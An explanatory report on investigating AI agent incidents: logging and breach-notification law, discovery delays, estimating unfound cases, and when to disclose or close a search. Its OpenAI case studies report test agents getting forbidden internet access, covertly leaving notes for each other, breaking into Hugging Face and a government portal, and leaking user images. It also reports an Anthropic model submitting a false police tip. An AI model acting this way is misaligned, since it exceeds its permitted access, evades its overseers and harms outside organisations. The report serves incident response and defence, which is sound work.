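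Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or deploy these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

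None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is not obvious whether rewording an agent's prompt would count as a significant change.

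The AI Act's logging rules may not preserve what investigators need, even when they apply. They cover high-risk systems, and a support agent that issues refunds is probably not one. Article 12 sets out purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but it specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification. It does not mention agent versions or the arguments of tool calls. Technical standards could fill in the details, but as of October 2026 only the one on quality management had appeared among those planned for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duty to retain logs also covers only those that the AI system generates, so it would not oblige a warehouse to keep its own.

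The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The possible need to investigate a fault is a legitimate purpose for a limited period, but it would be hard to defend as a reason to keep every customer's messages for ever. Lawyers may also prefer shorter retention. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

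Keeping different parts of the log for different periods is one way to reconcile these aims. The retailer could keep the run, version, order number and amount of each refund for a year, and delete the messages after three months. In the tenth month it could still find wrong refunds and the customers who received them, but it could no longer find false promises because the messages would be gone.

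After an incident, the retailer should also suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs immediately, before it knows how far back the fault goes. Suppose it deletes traces after 30 days, and the fault began 17 days before the Thursday when it withdrew the new version, two weeks before that version's release. If it suspends deletion that Thursday, it keeps every trace from the period of the fault. If it waits more than 13 days, it starts losing the oldest ones. If it waits until a customer complains five weeks later, it has lost all the traces from that period.

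## How long affected cases keep turning up

Some customers will complain weeks after the retailer has withdrawn the faulty version, because that is when the error first reaches them. The discovery tail is the period after containment in which investigators are still finding affected cases. To measure it, they need to keep four dates apart:

- Action: on Tuesday at 10:14, the agent saves Alan Smith's address in Anna Smith's account.
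- Detection: on Thursday morning, staff realise that the agent is making errors.
- Containment: on Thursday at noon, the retailer withdraws the new version.
- Last new case: perhaps three months later, investigators confirm the last affected customer.

Containment may come later than a team believes. OpenAI, for example, found another running copy of a model six days after the reported shutdown. It is even harder to tell when the last affected case has turned up, because a week without new cases could mean either that there are no more or that the next group of customers hasn't received their card statements yet.

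### Why errors surface late

Each kind of error has its own delay:

| Error | Who might notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refund too small | The customer | When the next card statement arrives |
| Refund too large | The retailer's accountants | At month-end, if they compare refunds with orders |
| Wrong delivery address | The customer | After their next order, perhaps months later |
| False promise that a delivery subscription will renew at the old price | The customer | At renewal, up to a year later |
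| Customer's address given to a stranger | Possibly nobody | Never, unless investigators look for it |

Many affected people never complain. Alan, for example, doesn't know that Anna has seen his address. When complaints stop, the retailer learns that the people who were going to complain soon have done so, but it learns very little about the others.

Some evidence belongs to other organisations, which have their own priorities. The courier may take weeks to answer a request for delivery records, and a bank may pass on a payment dispute long after the customer raised it.

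Investigators also find old cases by widening the search. Google did so in the Drift thefts, and Anthropic found its January incident this way in August. Nothing new had happened to the victims either time. Complaints tend to arrive gradually, while a wider search can produce many cases in one day, which matters when estimating how many are left to find.

### OpenAI's agents, May to October 2026

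OpenAI has kept finding affected cases over a long period while reviewing its own agents, and much of this is public. The agents were in training and testing, and many had access to the open internet, so they could reach far more systems than a support agent can.

Signs of trouble appeared well before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report dates the first to 8 May, when an agent without internet access tried to get online through an internal software store and failed. By 13 May agents were leaving notes for each other in the store, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

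On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The store became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the store, and they took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the notes, and tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

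Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July the two companies connected their investigations by matching stolen credentials, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

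By OpenAI's account, it detected the problem on 19 July, but one of its teams had seen related behaviour 54 days earlier. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios says more bluntly, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The date also matters for the search, because investigators who treated July as the start of the problem would have missed most of the cases that OpenAI later disclosed, which date from May and June.

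An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found the next large case and published its findings on 4 September. The case involved DseWiki, a German programming wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, then roughly 17,000 posts from agents using more than 3,700 names. The group rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

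OpenAI had apparently known that its agents were using a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses viewed the wiki. Researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the activity.

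OpenAI also explained why it had handled the two cases differently, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, largely as a question for research publications. The Hugging Face break-in had harmed other organisations' security, so OpenAI followed its security incident procedure and disclosed it the next day.

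On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that six sets of investigators had found agents' messages on more than ten other websites. One researcher counted 18 sites, and the group behind the wiki report counted 23. Many of the investigators had searched the web for text, usernames or obscure questions (such as cancer rates in Iowa) that also appeared on DseWiki. Some traced the activity to Microsoft cloud addresses that OpenAI sometimes uses, which is weaker evidence because other companies use Microsoft's cloud too.

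Most of the investigators identified the same core group of sites, but their list could still be missing many others, because many of the investigators had started from the same wiki and would miss agents that left different text. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." Another said that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the group's original report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

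OpenAI replied that it was conducting a broader review and had not identified other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face break-in. On 16 September it published a disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports on cases from the previous six months.

The number of known incidents kept rising. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) report in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that one person briefed on the review estimated OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and said the review would take months. Reuters had also reported that company lawyers discouraged investigators of the Hugging Face break-in from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denied. If the report is right, some cases turned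 up late because of a decision to limit the investigation's scope.

In early October OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this count included only notices sent by 26 September. The review was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI still considered Hugging Face the most severe case it had found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

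Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October. The four newest additions all dated from June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. An automated grader had assessed the agent's answers but did not consistently flag the behaviour, so a check at the time does not remove the need to search again later.

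These totals measure different things. The page lists published reports, the mid-September estimate is of incidents, and the figure of 100 is for organisations. Comparing two dozen in September with 19 in October would suggest that the problem had shrunk, when OpenAI had disclosed more cases. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a much larger figure from Axios, which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

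### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic also discovered a case late, as Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

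The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic disclosed the case publicly on 9 October. The Associated Press doesn't report when Anthropic found the submission, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before Anthropic found it.

The police had no reason to search their spam for a tip written by a model until Anthropic told them about it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to detectives, so it probably didn't affect an investigation. If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone warned them.

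The delays in four of the 2026 cases varied widely:

| Case | Action | Company found it | Company told the organisation | Time from action to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | August | 10 September | 10–14 weeks |
| New South Wales bushfire data | June | 29 September | After a 48-hour review | 13–17 weeks |
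| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Date not reported | 7 October | Nearly 12 weeks |

Hugging Face had the shortest delay, but it was the only one of the four known to have detected the activity itself. The others depended on the AI company to find the action in its own records.

### Estimating how many cases are still to come

Insurers have a similar problem. At the end of a year, they have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. They estimate the number from how quickly claims arrived in earlier years. If $n_t$ is the number of cases known on day $t$, and $F_t$ is the share of the final total that past incidents had reached by that day, the estimated total is

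$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_t}{F_t}$$

Suppose the retailer has its 72 named cases of wrong refunds on day 7 after containment. If 40% of cases in past incidents had turned up by then, it should expect 72 / 0.4 = 180 in total. If only 25% had, it should expect 288. The estimates differ by 108 customers solely because of the percentage taken from past incidents, so the retailer needs reliable records of when those cases turned up.

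Suppose it consists of two earlier incidents:

| Earlier incident | Known on day 7 | Known on day 30 | Known on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discounts | 30 | 54 | 75 |
| Wrong gift-card balances | 12 | 30 | 48 |

With day 90 as the end, the day-7 shares are 40% and 25%. Pooling the two incidents gives 34% and an estimate of about 211 cases, but with only two incidents the retailer should report the full range of 180 to 288. The estimate improves with time. If the retailer knows of 120 cases on day 30, the same two incidents imply a total between 167 and 192.

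However, cases may keep turning up after day 90. If customers keep discovering wrong gift-card balances and that incident eventually reaches 60 cases, its day-7 share falls to 20%, and the estimated total based on the 72 known cases becomes 360. Recent incidents make the tail look shorter than it is because some of their cases haven't surfaced yet.

The method also assumes that investigators find cases the same way as before. Suppose the retailer recalculates every refund from its order on day 8, which brings its count to about 146. Dividing by 40% would give 365, but the old share no longer applies because the count rose as a result of a faster search. The sample of traces gives a better estimate here, between 130 and 230 faulty runs, because it doesn't rely on any history. That range fits the 40% pattern better than the 25% one.

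Few organisations are likely to have a useful history of agent incidents. Insurers can draw on thousands of similar claims, but a company may have had only two or three incidents with agents, each with a different fault, prompt and set of tools. If it stopped looking after a week, it never learned the total number of affected cases. If it kept looking, it may not have recorded when it found each one.

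The retailer can start by recording the date of the action and the date of discovery for every case. Meanwhile, it could estimate the delay between them from past errors by its human staff. Customers who receive £20 too little probably take about as long to complain whether a person or an agent made the mistake. This estimate would apply to errors that customers complain about, but not to errors that only a log search can find.

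### Whether to announce early

An early announcement is likely to give the wrong number. If the retailer announces 72 affected customers and later raises the figure to 180, it may look as though it was hiding something. An early statement can also reassure people who may still be affected. For example, Google's first post on the Drift thefts may have led companies that used Drift only for email to stop checking.

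Waiting also allows more harm. Suppose 370 customers still have a wrong address on file but have not yet had a parcel go astray. If 10% of them order each week, about 127 parcels will go to the wrong place during a four-week delay (370 × (1 − 0.9⁴)). The retailer could prevent this by asking these customers to confirm their addresses, even if it doesn't yet know how many other people the fault affected.

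The Australian government made a similar complaint about OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had found the intrusion into the health data portal in August and reported it on 10 September, in an email to a general government inbox. Seetharaman and colleagues report that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable. In the wiki case, DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, heard from OpenAI only after Satter and Seetharaman had presented their findings to the company.

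Uncertainty about the total justifies caution with public figures, but not a delay in telling a person or organisation whose case investigators have already confirmed. A short check before each notice is reasonable. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI took 48 hours over the New South Wales case, though it had taken about three months to find the case.

People in the candidate set are harder to decide about, because customers may start to ignore warnings if too many are false alarms. The retailer should write to them early if they can easily protect themselves, for example by checking an address. Otherwise it can investigate further before writing.

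An organisation can publish its totals in stages. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement about Hugging Face on 21 July, and its 29 July update mentioned work to establish the impact on other organisations. The retailer could announce on day 7 that it has confirmed 72 wrong refunds, expects between 130 and 290, and will update the figures in two weeks. It should also say what it is counting, since one customer may have had several wrong refunds.

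### Deadlines that expire before the count is complete

The law sometimes sets a deadline for reporting. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A breach can be accidental, as when the agent gave Alan's address to Anna, who had no right to it. A refund of the wrong amount would not normally count as a breach by itself.

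If investigators confirm the disclosure at 15:00 on Thursday, the deadline is 15:00 on Sunday, because weekends count. By then the retailer may still be working through up to 50,000 row views to find out whose details the agent passed on. The regulation requires the notice to give approximate numbers of people and records only where possible, and it lets the retailer supply the rest in phases without undue further delay. If the retailer misses the 72-hour deadline, it has to explain why.

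The retailer could therefore report one confirmed disclosure on Sunday, state that the agent may have read the records of up to 50,000 other people, and describe the search under way. It must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Alan might be at high risk if he had moved to escape a violent partner, so investigators cannot judge the risk from the number of cases alone.

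If an outside vendor runs the agent for the retailer, the vendor must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay. The contract should set that deadline in hours, because the retailer cannot begin its own search of the vendor's logs until it knows about the breach.

The AI Act has separate rules for serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most disruptive incidents, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so this duty probably has little practical effect yet. The retailer's wrong refunds would not count as a serious incident.

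Article 55 already applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and requires them to report incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets limits of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents. Nolan attributes these limits to Article 55 rather than to the code. The code also calls for updates while an incident remains unresolved.

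The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the case before or after the researchers published it. According to Nolan, no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents at the time.

### When to close the search

Without agreed criteria, a search tends to end when people get tired or the budget runs out. The retailer should write down its criteria early, before anybody knows which answer would be convenient. It could use these:

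| Condition for closing | Test for the retailer |
|---|---|
| The fault has stopped | No run of the faulty version, and no job it scheduled, has been active for 30 days |
| The scope is complete | Someone outside the team has listed every relevant log, and investigators have searched each one or recorded why they cannot |
| The search works | It finds at least 45 of 50 planted cases, and a fresh random sample of 300 discarded conversations contains no affected ones |
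| Other organisations have answered | The warehouse, courier and bank have replied, or have missed a final deadline that the retailer recorded |
| Delayed effects have had time to appear | Two month-ends have passed, and somebody is responsible for checking later renewals |
| New cases have stopped | Nobody has found one for 30 days |
| No case is simply waiting | Investigators have confirmed or cleared each case, or told the customer what they cannot establish |

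These thresholds suit refunds but would be too loose for medical records. The first three conditions matter most, because a month with no new cases is weak evidence if the search was poor.

How weak depends on how long the remaining cases take to surface. If $k$ cases are left, each has the same chance of surfacing on any given day, and the average delay is $d$ days, the chance of hearing about none of them in $t$ days is

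$$e^{-kt/d}$$

With five cases left and an average delay of 30 days, the chance of a month with no new reports is below 1%. If the average delay is 180 days, as it might be for promises about renewals, the chance is 43%. Errors that nobody will ever notice produce no reports, however many are left, so only a search can find them.

Cost can also justify closing an investigation. Suppose another round of reading would take 100 hours at £30 an hour and probably find five more wrong refunds. If each missed refund costs £60, the retailer would spend £3,000 to avoid £300 in losses. It would do better to invite customers to check their refunds. If the errors were wrong doses in prescriptions, and missing one could cost £100,000, the same round would be worthwhile even with a 5% chance of finding one.

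When a case turns up after the search has closed, investigators should first find out why they missed it. If a customer reports a short refund that was already among the 240 doubtful ones, they can add it to the confirmed set and leave the search closed. If the case comes from a log that nobody searched, or from a date before the fault window, they should reopen the search to cover the rest of that log or the earlier dates.

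The retailer should keep some of the evidence after it closes the search. A customer whose subscription renews in eleven months may complain then about a promise recorded only in the agent's messages. The retailer could keep the messages of customers with upcoming renewals until their renewal dates have passed, and delete the rest on the normal schedule.
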